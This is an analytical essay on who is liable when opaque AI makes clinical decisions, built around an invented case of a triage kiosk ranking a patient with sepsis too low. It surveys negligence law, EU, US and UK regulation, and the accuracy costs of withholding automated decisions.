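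More radically, the Taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead a court to approach causation differently, as the House of Lords did in *Fairchild* (2002). Science couldn't show whose asbestos had caused the workers' cancer, so the court let them succeed by proving that an employer had materially increased their risk. Berz is more cautious, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 that *Fairchild* is a narrow exception. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce thinks "liability gaps" may emerge where autonomous systems make the decisions and claimants can't prove causation.

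### Suing the maker instead

The daughter could also sue the kiosk's maker. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a maker that took every care is still liable for harm from a defective product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

The Act does not clearly cover software. Clyde & Co think a chatbot may not count as a product, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might. The kiosk has a screen and sensors, so it looks more like the radiology equipment. If the hospital had installed the same software on its own tablets, the daughter might have no claim under the Act. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, plans to review the definition of a product. The EU has already rewritten its rules in a directive that member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and allows courts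 to presume a defect when the claimant has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

The daughter needs to know more about the model for this claim than for the one against the hospital, because she has to prove the defect. A single wrong ranking wouldn't prove it, since good triage systems also miss patients. Wei and colleagues add that lawyers could dispute whether a missed diagnosis makes a product unsafe or merely disappointing. That distinction seems slight for a machine meant to identify people who can't wait. Her best evidence would be a pattern, such as feverish patients dropping to priority 4 whenever they choose "back pain". Either a faithful explanation or the re-runs might reveal the pattern.

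Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They attribute the low number partly to the cost of litigation, which rises with technical complexity. Patients who can't afford to prove a defect tend to sue the doctor or the hospital instead. More automation may shift some of that liability to developers. Pinsent Masons report the Taskforce's view that the more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

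Parliament could make most of these arguments unnecessary by making healthcare providers strictly liable for harm from medical AI. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* considers this reform on the ground that claimants cannot pinpoint how an error arose in a black-box system. The daughter would then be paid without anyone having to establish why the software ranked her mother as it did, so she might never learn the reason.

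### Defending a decision on the whole of the evidence

Doctors who receive an AI output as advice are in a better position than the hospital. McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability*, argue that these doctors can defend their decisions without explaining the model. Post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to support a defence. The legal standard is reasonableness, so a court compares the doctor with a colleague in a similar situation who had similar resources, and considers everything the doctor could reasonably have known. The AI's output is one piece of evidence, and the doctor should record how it fitted with the rest.

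Their first example is a tool that predicts whether patients are ready to go home, meaning they are unlikely to be back in hospital within 48 hours. It gives the same prediction for two patients. One lives in the city centre, has private insurance and could easily return if the prediction were wrong. The other lives in a rural area, is under-insured and has a history of not seeking care when she needs it. An attentive doctor would see that a mistake is more dangerous for the second patient, and a court might find that the doctor should have taken this into account. A heat map or a list of influential inputs would help little here, because the relevant facts are about the patient's life and may never have been given to the model.

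In the second, a doctor types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to look for possible diagnoses. Its maker warned users that it could produce false information and that they shouldn't use it for medical advice, so the doctor takes on the liability for relying on it. McCradden and Stedman compare accepting its answer outright to adopting a random search result as the diagnosis. They advise the doctor to ask what a similar physician would do without ChatGPT, what other evidence supports the plan, and what would happen if the plan were wrong.

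This account is convincing for advisory outputs and fits *Bolam* well, but it depends on a clinician being there to gather the rest of the evidence. McCradden and Stedman call it highly unlikely that an AI prediction would be a clinician's only source of information. At the kiosk, the decision was based on the prediction alone. If a hospital automated the discharge tool in the same way, it would send both patients home on the same score, unless the tool included distance to the hospital.

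Part of the argument still holds. The hospital can point to all the evidence for using the kiosk, including the test results, its nurses' error rate and how long patients waited before the kiosk was introduced. It can also find experts to defend priority 4 from the chart. But it can't produce a record, made at the time, of someone weighing that evidence for this woman.

### When a doctor must follow the machine

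Berz thinks good statistics and the doctor's own judgement aren't enough. Berz proposes that before a hospital adopts a tool, clinicians should know what it is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly. Once the tool is in use, each output should come with enough information for a clinician to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it. For a cancer risk of 0.72, a display might show the features behind the estimate, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient resembles the people in the training data.

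These requirements determine only when a doctor has a duty to follow AI, not when anyone may use it. The duty arises only if the tool has regulatory approval, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and its output is interpretable. Until then, doctors may use their own judgement. They may also rely on an output they can't interpret if an examination or laboratory results confirm it. But Berz says that when the consequences are grave, the lack of a discernible rationale may itself oblige the doctor to investigate further.

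That last point comes close to the withholding rule. A kiosk can't investigate further, so on Berz's reasoning a hospital would need to send potentially grave cases to a nurse whenever the software gives no intelligible reason. But hospitals use triage to find out which cases are grave, so it would be difficult to know beforehand which ones to send. Berz also considers it riskier to rely on tools that mainly speed up work than on tools that improve diagnosis. A hospital that bought the kiosk to save nurses' time would have a weaker defence than one that bought it because nurses were missing sepsis.

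The statistics are insufficient because a system that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in the case, and one that helps patients overall may do worse for minorities or people with rare conditions. Both reasons are sound, but explanations are an odd remedy for them. The hospital would have learned more about where its system was weak by counting errors among patients with kidney infections than by reading an account of each ranking. Berz also relies on feature scores and heat maps to explain outputs, although these can misrepresent how the model reached them, and clinicians often miss errors even when using them. The framework would work better if it required reasons that a clinician could check against the patient, which is the middle form of the rule.

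### How an explanation moves the blame

Wei and colleagues argue that explainability determines how liability is divided between clinician and manufacturer, and therefore how clinicians behave. They compare an "Oracle", which gives only a diagnosis, with an "AI Colleague", which can justify its conclusions as well as a doctor could.

Suppose a doctor using an Oracle cares only about avoiding liability. If she rejects its advice and it was right, she is liable for the full damages. If she accepts its advice and it was wrong, she pays only a share *s*, because she can say that the advice misled her, and the manufacturer pays the rest. She minimizes her expected liability by accepting the advice whenever the Oracle's accuracy exceeds *s*/(1 + *s*). That threshold is 50% if she would pay all the damages and 33% if she would pay half, so following a system that is wrong most of the time can minimize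 her liability. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves at the patient's expense.

The Colleague changes the doctor's incentives, because a doctor who can read its reasoning has no excuse for missing a mistake in it. In Wei and colleagues' model, she alone is liable, both for accepting the system's mistakes and for rejecting its correct answers. They assume that she catches a share *k* × *p* × *E* of the mistakes and rejects a share (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*) of the correct answers, where *k* is her diligence, *p* the system's accuracy and *E* its explainability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gives these results for a fairly diligent doctor (*k* = 0.8) and a system that is right for 70 of 100 patients (*p* = 0.7).

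| Errors per 100 patients | Always agrees | Judges each case, full explanations (*E* = 1) | Judges each case, poor explanations (*E* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a wrong output | 30 | 13 | 22 |
| Rejects a right output | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 17 | 31 |

With full explanations, she can nearly halve her errors by thinking for herself. With poor ones, she is slightly better off agreeing every time.

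The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The formula assumes that better explanations help doctors catch mistakes, but the experiments with clinicians mostly failed to show this. The Oracle model also assumes the system is equally likely to be right whatever the doctor thinks. But a system might be right for 90% of patients overall and only 40% of those where an experienced doctor disagrees with it, in which case she would often be safer disagreeing. Under *Bolam*, a doctor who rejects good advice for sensible reasons also isn't liable just because the advice was right.

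The argument is more persuasive when applied to manufacturers. If an explanation makes the doctor responsible for errors, the manufacturer has a reason to supply one whether or not it helps anybody. Wei and colleagues answer that liability returns to the manufacturer when an explanation misrepresents how the system reached its conclusion. But the doctor would have to prove the misrepresentation, which researchers find hard to do even with full access to the model.

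There is no clinician at the kiosk to blame. Wei and colleagues wrote about systems designed to assist practitioners, and they accept that software that made decisions independently would expand the manufacturer's liability. Explanations could still affect the hospital's legal position, and might weaken it. If the kiosk had logged "back pain lowered priority" for hundreds of feverish patients and nobody had read the log, the daughter's lawyers could argue that the hospital had the warning on file.

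### What official and professional bodies advise

Fewer than one in ten countries had liability standards for AI errors in a World Health Organization survey of its European region, published in November 2025 and cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*. In England, the most practical guidance comes from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS. Its guidance, last updated in September 2026, says that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* still apply, that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools, and that patients are far more likely to sue the NHS body than the developer.

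NHS Resolution tells clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. It wants hospitals to record which version of each tool was in use, how clinicians considered its outputs and why they followed or overrode them. Its indemnity schemes cover negligent care that involves AI, so a trust wouldn't lose its cover just for using the kiosk. But NHS Resolution treats AI as a support for clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", and the kiosk would need that authorisation.

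The guidance also says that a recommendation or decision must be interpretable by the clinician, "just as with any other tool used in healthcare". Clinicians interpret blood tests without knowing how the laboratory machine produced a particular number. If NHS Resolution means "interpretable" in that sense, a clinician would need to know what priority 4 means and how far to trust it, and a black box can meet that standard. If it means that a clinician must be able to see why this patient got priority 4, the kiosk fails. A claimant's lawyer would surely argue for the stricter reading.

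The AMA issued two frameworks in October 2026. The first, published on 13 October, covers AI agents that perform clinical functions (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Under it, providers should assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The second, issued on 29 October, sets out in more detail which parties should be responsible for decisions, actions and failures (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong*). By the first framework's criteria, the nurses on duty would bear almost none of the responsibility for the kiosk, because the hospital had the authority to remove their check and the maker probably knew most about the software's weaknesses.

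On 9 November the AMA's delegates went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. They also want vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable, instead of physicians, when a defective product harms a patient. If every wrong output counted as a defect, a doctor in Wei and colleagues' Oracle model would pay nothing whether she agreed or disagreed with the AI, so she would have no selfish reason to do either. The Taskforce takes a different view of doctors who decline AI. In an example reported by Clyde & Co, a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumours might be negligent if that choice didn't withstand logical analysis.

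In a survey the American Medical Association published in March 2026, physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions needed to build their trust in AI.

### How jurors might see it

English judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury, but American malpractice cases often go before one. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors might react. They gave each person in a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm.

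When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect physicians. This partly supports Wei and colleagues, since following the AI was sometimes safer. But jurors also seem to care whether the treatment was ordinary practice, much as an English court would.

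Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some read that an AI system had missed it too, and others that the AI had found it. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, against 50% when it had missed it. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate, which tended to help the radiologist. A doctor who overrules software looks more sensible when jurors know that it raises many false alarms.

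A lawyer could present the system's error rate as evidence of its performance without explaining how the model reached its outputs. That evidence might help the daughter as easily as the hospital. Jurors might forgive the hospital if they heard that the kiosk had missed fewer sick patients than nurses had, but they might not if they also heard how often it missed patients with a fever and back pain. The defendant in both experiments was a physician, so the results can't show whether jurors would be harsher on a hospital that had left the decision to a machine.

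## What does the law already require?

Negligence law matters only once a patient has come to harm, but data protection law and device regulation apply from the day the hospital switches the kiosk on. Such laws could forbid decisions that nobody can explain, allow them but require an explanation for patients afterwards, or require only records and human oversight. Laws in the European Union, the United States and Britain combine these approaches. None of them contains the withholding rule as such, although European data protection law comes close indirectly.

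### Europe's limit on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court treated this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. Guidelines from European data protection authorities list an effect on someone's access to health services as an example of a significant effect. A ranking that kept a woman with sepsis waiting for more than four hours should easily count as having such an effect.

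Article 22 has exceptions, but they are narrower for health data. The hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. Hospitals normally use health data under the provision for medical care, but Article 22 doesn't allow automated decisions under that provision or the one for saving the life of someone who can't consent. A European hospital therefore couldn't run the kiosk just because it missed fewer sick patients than nurses did.

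The hospital could ask for consent on the kiosk's first screen. But consent counts only if people can refuse without suffering for it, so the hospital would also need to offer a nurse at a desk. If the queue for the nurse were two hours longer, a patient in pain would have little choice.

This prohibition depends on whether a person was involved in the decision and has little to do with whether the decision can be explained. If no person was involved, Article 22 would cover a short scoring rule that anyone could check on paper, just as it covers the neural network, but it would not cover a black-box model whose output a nurse properly considered. Compared with the withholding rule, Article 22 is therefore too broad, because it covers some decisions that can be explained, and too narrow, because it leaves out some that can't.

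The nurse's involvement also has to be meaningful. In the SCHUFA case, a credit agency produced a score and a bank made the lending decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A hospital probably couldn't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a nurse confirm 200 rankings a shift without opening a patient's record.

### What counts as an explanation

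Where the law allows a fully automated decision, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of the person's own result. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in favour of the second reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

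The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, known as CK in the judgment, because she was too great a risk according to an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court asked an expert what information she should have received. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year of other scores calculated the same way so that she could check hers.

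The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It didn't adopt the expert's list. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The firm also couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

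Suppose the woman at the kiosk had survived and asked for an explanation. The hospital could have told her that the software used her age, her answers and her five vital signs, that she would have been priority 2 if she had chosen "fever" instead of "back pain", and that a pulse of 128 would have made no difference. Reviewers can learn this by re-running the preserved model. On a plain reading of the judgment, a hospital can explain a black box's decision without knowing how the model works inside, provided the hospital can still run it.

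This standard requires much less detail than the strong form of the withholding rule, but both require the explanation to be true to what was actually applied. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference between the good score it reported to CK and the assessment that led to her refusal. If triage software wrote that back pain is seldom dangerous, when a receptionist's note had decided the ranking, that explanation might satisfy the middle form of the rule but shouldn't satisfy Article 15.

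This kind of account may not be enough for a clinical decision. The court said only that the Austrian judges "could" find it sufficient, and CK's case concerned a credit score. A scan has no menu choice that could have been different, and a patient would learn nothing from being told that different pixels would have produced a different diagnosis. Hospitals would probably have to describe the region of the image that mattered, and that description would have all the weaknesses of heat maps.

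Trade secrets don't automatically override the right either. Austrian law had generally denied people access when that would reveal a business secret, but the court rejected blanket exclusions of this kind. An organisation that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

This amounts to an indirect rule for withholding automated decisions. A hospital that automates a decision must explain it on request. If the hospital knows that the system's maker deletes old versions or refuses to run tests, it knows it will break the law the first time a patient asks for an explanation. It would be sensible to leave the decision to a nurse until the maker changes its practices.

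This protection doesn't extend to patients whose clinicians only consulted the software, because this part of Article 15 covers only fully automated decisions. The GDPR also doesn't apply to the personal data of people who have died, and leaves the matter to each member state. The woman's daughter therefore couldn't use the Court of Justice's ruling, although it describes quite well what she wants to know.

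### Triage under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't ban black-box models from medicine, but it places duties on the makers of systems it classes as high-risk and on "deployers", the organisations that use them. Most clinical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare and software that sorts emergency calls and dispatches ambulances. The entry is badly drafted, and a maker might argue that it covers only dispatching, although that reading would make the words about triage redundant.

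Several articles set out what high-risk systems need:

- **Article 12:** the system must automatically record events while it runs.
- **Article 13:** the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and must come with instructions on its accuracy and limits.
- **Article 14:** people must be able to oversee the system, recognise automation bias, override an output and stop the system.
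- **Article 26:** deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties are looser than they sound. Six months of logs would be little use at an inquest that concludes years after the death. Makers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but none of these articles requires anyone to keep a working copy of a superseded version, which is what the reviewers in the triage case needed most. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover any features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable", so a maker whose product has no such features can apparently leave that part out.

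Article 14 also does not clearly require a nurse to check each ranking. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for triage, which suggests that a nurse watching the whole waiting room on a screen, with the power to move people up, could be enough, though the hospital in the invented case had nobody doing this.

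Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation to anyone who believes that a decision with significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output. A patient could therefore use it if a nurse glanced at the software's ranking and left them at priority 4. Article 86 adds nothing where the GDPR already provides an explanation.

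But Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whose radiologist missed a tumour while relying on opaque imaging software has no right to an explanation under it, because that software is high-risk only as a medical device. A triage kiosk is probably a medical device too, but Article 86 still covers it because Annex III lists triage under access to essential services, near credit scoring and welfare benefits. This distinction may look arbitrary, since the patient with the tumour has lost at least as much, but it fits the argument that people who are ranked against one another have a stronger claim to reasons than people who receive a diagnosis.

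Most of this has yet to take effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for medical devices and other regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A kiosk maker might argue for the later date because its product belongs to both groups. Article 86 seems to be outside the chapter whose dates changed, so a patient could argue that it already applies. The hospital would reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

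The classification is still in dispute. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe told the European Commission that its draft guidelines leave uncertainty about devices that combine AI with fixed rules. Many triage products could work this way. For example, a fixed rule could send anyone with very low oxygen to be seen immediately, while a neural network handles everyone else. The association wants to know whether the whole product or only the network counts as AI. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

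### The American test of independent review

American federal law contains a test that sounds like the withholding rule but works differently. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, so its makers can sell it without going to the FDA. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
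- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that its maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains the last condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Makers should describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and roughly how the algorithm works. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. The agency expects this even when the algorithm is complex or secret. It doesn't ask for a faithful account of how the model weighed a particular patient's data, and it's debatable how much of a neural network's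 recommendation a doctor could review with the information it does ask for.

The revision relaxed some other parts of the test. The FDA used to regard software as a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the remaining conditions. It still holds that software for urgent decisions fails the test, because the clinician won't have time to review the recommendation. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even clinicians with plenty of time often miss errors.

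The kiosk fails because it analyses sensor readings, it helps with urgent decisions, and no professional receives its recommendation. Replacing its neural network with a short scoring rule would change none of this, so in this case too the legal outcome depends more on the absence of a clinician than on the model's opacity.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but its maker needs the FDA's permission, usually by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, the FDA can set conditions that later products of that type must also meet. When it cleared the eye-screening system now called LumineticsCore in 2018, the conditions included documentation of the algorithm, an analysis of hazards, clinical data on how often the software was right, and training for users. They did not include showing why the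 software would reach its result for a particular patient. In 2024 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts jointly published principles on transparency, in which they ask makers to communicate a model's logic "when available".

American law thus gives the makers of advisory software something like a choice between letting doctors check the basis of its recommendations and satisfying the FDA that the product is safe and works. If nobody can review the software's output, the FDA requires more evidence, which is roughly what London wanted. But London wanted trials that follow patients, and the FDA has cleared many imaging products based on tests against stored scans.

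Some states are much stricter about health insurers. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from letting AI refuse, delay or cut care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history, and the plan must give clinical reasons for a refusal. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 forbids firms that review insurance claims from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part.

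California's rules come closer to the middle form than anything American law requires of hospitals. They restrict only refusals, so a plan may let software approve care but not refuse it. A low triage priority affects a patient much as a refusal does, so a legislature following the same logic might let a kiosk move people up the queue on its own but require a nurse's involvement before anyone is told to wait.

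### Britain's rules and the National Commission

British data protection law started out as a copy of the GDPR. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed more automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided that people can find out about them, comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a decision uses health data and no person is meaningfully involved, the organisation still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

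Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It regulates clinical AI mainly as a medical device, and much of that regulation is light. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that makers of many AI devices classify their own products as Class I, the lowest risk class, and that regulators therefore know little about the risks and benefits to patients. If the kiosk's maker had done this, an outside body might never have examined the tests from the two other hospitals.

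The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission spent a year considering what should change and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It heard from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Health Foundation held workshops with 78 members of the public and found that accuracy was their top priority and that they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI.

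Monitoring gets the most attention. The Commission wants regulators to follow AI devices throughout their working lives instead of relying on one approval at the start. New models would begin on "L-plates", the signs British learner drivers display, and would be closely supervised until they proved safe in real use. Makers would report when a product's performance declined, and could be fined for breaking the rules. HTN reports that 73% of those who answered the Commission's earlier call for evidence disagreed that the current rules do enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the wider public may be less critical.

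The Commission wants patients to know when AI is used in their care and the public to be able to look up safety problems with a particular device. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) expects makers to provide labels that change as the product does, and model cards, which are short documents setting out a product's purpose, performance and limits. All of this describes the product, and neither the MHRA's announcement nor the summaries by HTN and several law firms mention a recommendation that patients should receive the reasons for a single decision.

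One of the Commission's principles could still lead in that direction. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a response from the trade association techUK, describes it as the idea that nobody should be left responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. If a nurse must confirm rankings without knowing what drives them, the principle implies that either the nurse should get an explanation or someone else should be responsible. The Commission seems to favour the second option. It warns that clinicians can become "liability sinks", who take the blame for faults in systems they didn't design, and recommends that contracts between makers and hospitals specify who does what.

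*National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) finds strong arguments for a duty of human oversight in British law, and reasons that supervisors who perform this duty negligently should be liable. But it doubts that liability would always be fair, because a practitioner may be unable to tell why a system gave a particular answer.

In an earlier government paper, *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the MHRA accepted that makers should state how far people can interpret and question the basis of a device's outputs. A maker could comply by stating that nobody can do so, but a hospital would at least know that before buying the device.

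The Commission proposes that the Department of Health and Social Care bring the relevant organisations together to ensure that patients can obtain redress when their care falls below what they could reasonably expect. The proposal does not specify how a patient would prove that their care fell short. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, called the lack of specific recommendations on product liability law disappointing.

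The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this changes no law immediately. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. That guidance could matter for clinical reviews because it covers how makers may replace one version of a product with another.

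### Where the kiosk would stand

The invented hospital is in England, but the answers would differ if it were elsewhere.

| Place | Could the kiosk rank patients with no nurse? | What could the woman have asked for if she had lived? | What can her daughter get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Only with explicit consent or a specific law | An explanation of how her data led to priority 4 | Whatever national law allows |
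| England | Much the same, though the legal route may also involve a contract | Information about the decision and its logic, and a human review | Her mother's records and an account of what happened |
| United States | Only with FDA permission for that use | Her records | Her mother's records, if she represents the estate |

In England, the hospital's most obvious problem is that it automated a decision based on health data. The invented case doesn't mention a consent screen, and no English law specifically authorises unsupervised triage by software. The hospital might cite its general legal powers to provide care, but it would also have to show a substantial public interest.

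In the United States, the kiosk's maker would be the first to answer questions. If the FDA had cleared the software only to help nurses, the hospital would have been using it in a way the FDA never assessed. If the FDA had cleared it to work alone, the evidence would have included the two earlier tests, and the agency would have had no reason to ask why the software ranked one woman as it did.

In England, two older laws that don't mention AI put the daughter in a better position than the data protection rules alone would. The Access to Health Records Act 1990 lets anyone who may have a claim arising from a patient's death see the relevant records, and it requires the hospital to explain any terms they couldn't otherwise understand. The daughter would therefore get the log and an explanation of what priority 4 means.

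The other is the duty of candour, which has applied to NHS hospitals since 2014. When an unintended incident in a patient's care appears to have led to their death, the hospital must give the family a truthful account of everything it knows about the incident, an apology, and later the results of any further enquiries. The duty doesn't require the hospital to investigate the model. But if its reviewers re-ran version 4.2 and found that choosing "fever" would have moved the mother up to priority 2, the hospital would have to tell her daughter in writing.

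## What does withholding decisions cost patients, and how can the cost be limited?

An investigation like that might persuade the hospital to stop the kiosk from ranking patients on its own. Whether patients would then be safer depends on what happens to them instead. A nurse might rank them more accurately than the software or less accurately, might take an hour to reach them, or might not be there. London's warning that a preference for explainable models can be lethal is partly quantitative, so it helps to work through some numbers.

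### When withholding prevents errors

Suppose an AI system would make the wrong decision for 5% of patients, and clinicians would for 10%. If the system decides all of 10,000 cases, it makes 500 errors. If the hospital withholds 40% of the decisions at random and gives them to clinicians, the system makes 300 errors in its 6,000 cases and the clinicians make 400 in their 4,000, for a total of 700.

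The total changes if the withheld cases are ones that the system finds hard.

| AI's error rate on the 4,000 withheld cases | AI's errors in the other 6,000 | Clinicians' errors in the 4,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (chosen at random) | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| 10% | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 12% | 20 | 400 | 420 |

Withholding reduces errors only if the system would be wrong more often than clinicians on the withheld cases. The total number of errors is *E* − *N*(*a* − *h*), where *E* is the number of errors the system would make if it decided every case, *N* is the number of withheld cases, and *a* and *h* are the error rates of the system and the clinicians on those cases. In the last row, the total is 500 − 4,000 × (0.12 − 0.10) = 420.

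The table's figures favor withholding because they assume that clinicians still err in only 10% of the cases that are hard for the system. Patients with vague symptoms are often hard for clinicians too. If clinicians got 15% of the withheld cases wrong, the total in the last row would be 620, and the hospital would have done better to withhold nothing.

A hospital gains more by withholding fewer decisions and choosing them well. If it could find 1,000 cases that contained 400 of the system's 500 errors, and clinicians got 10% of those cases wrong, total errors would fall to 200, with 100 made by clinicians and 100 by the system.

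Under the strong form of the withholding rule, a hospital would withhold all 10,000 decisions of a black-box system, resulting in 1,000 errors. Under the middle form, it would withhold only the decisions that lack good medical reasons. If those decisions were wrong no more often than the rest, the hospital would in effect be withholding decisions at random, and withholding 40% of the 10,000 would cause 200 extra errors.

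Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Seeing someone with a sprained ankle too early delays other patients by a few minutes, while making someone with sepsis wait can kill her. A hospital could reasonably prefer 700 errors to 500 if nearly all of the extra ones involved sprained ankles, so it should count the dangerous errors separately.

### Delays, and places with no clinician

The arithmetic assumes a clinician takes over at once. If 200 people a day use the kiosk, the hospital withholds 40% of the rankings, and a nurse needs five minutes to assess each affected patient, the checks take nearly seven hours of nursing time a day. Nurses can't spend those hours giving antibiotics to patients who already have a diagnosis.

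The hospital could protect patients during the delay by treating every withheld ranking as priority 2 until a nurse arrives. That would have helped the woman, and it works as long as the software withholds few rankings. If 40% of the people in the waiting room are priority 2, staff can no longer use the label to decide whom to see first.

In some places no clinician is available to take over when the software's decision is withheld. Suppose a clinic with no eye specialist screens 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have eye disease that needs attention. If its software is as accurate as LumineticsCore was in the trial that led to its clearance, it will miss about 13 of the 100 and send about 84 healthy people for an examination they don't need. If the clinic withholds the software's decisions and nobody else looks at the photographs, all 100 will be missed. If a specialist in another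 town can read the photographs within a week, the main harm is a delay of up to a week, which matters little for most eye disease but would matter a great deal for sepsis.

### Would an interpretable model be less accurate?

A hospital could avoid much of this harm to patients if it could buy an interpretable model as accurate as the black box. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers often don't have to give up accuracy to make a model interpretable. Once they have carefully prepared data with meaningful features, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

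In one of Rudin's examples, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding false assumptions and faults in the data, and trying again. In another example, three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. Typing mistakes are also more likely on long questionnaires. If staff enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. An accuracy test on clean data won't show these mistakes.

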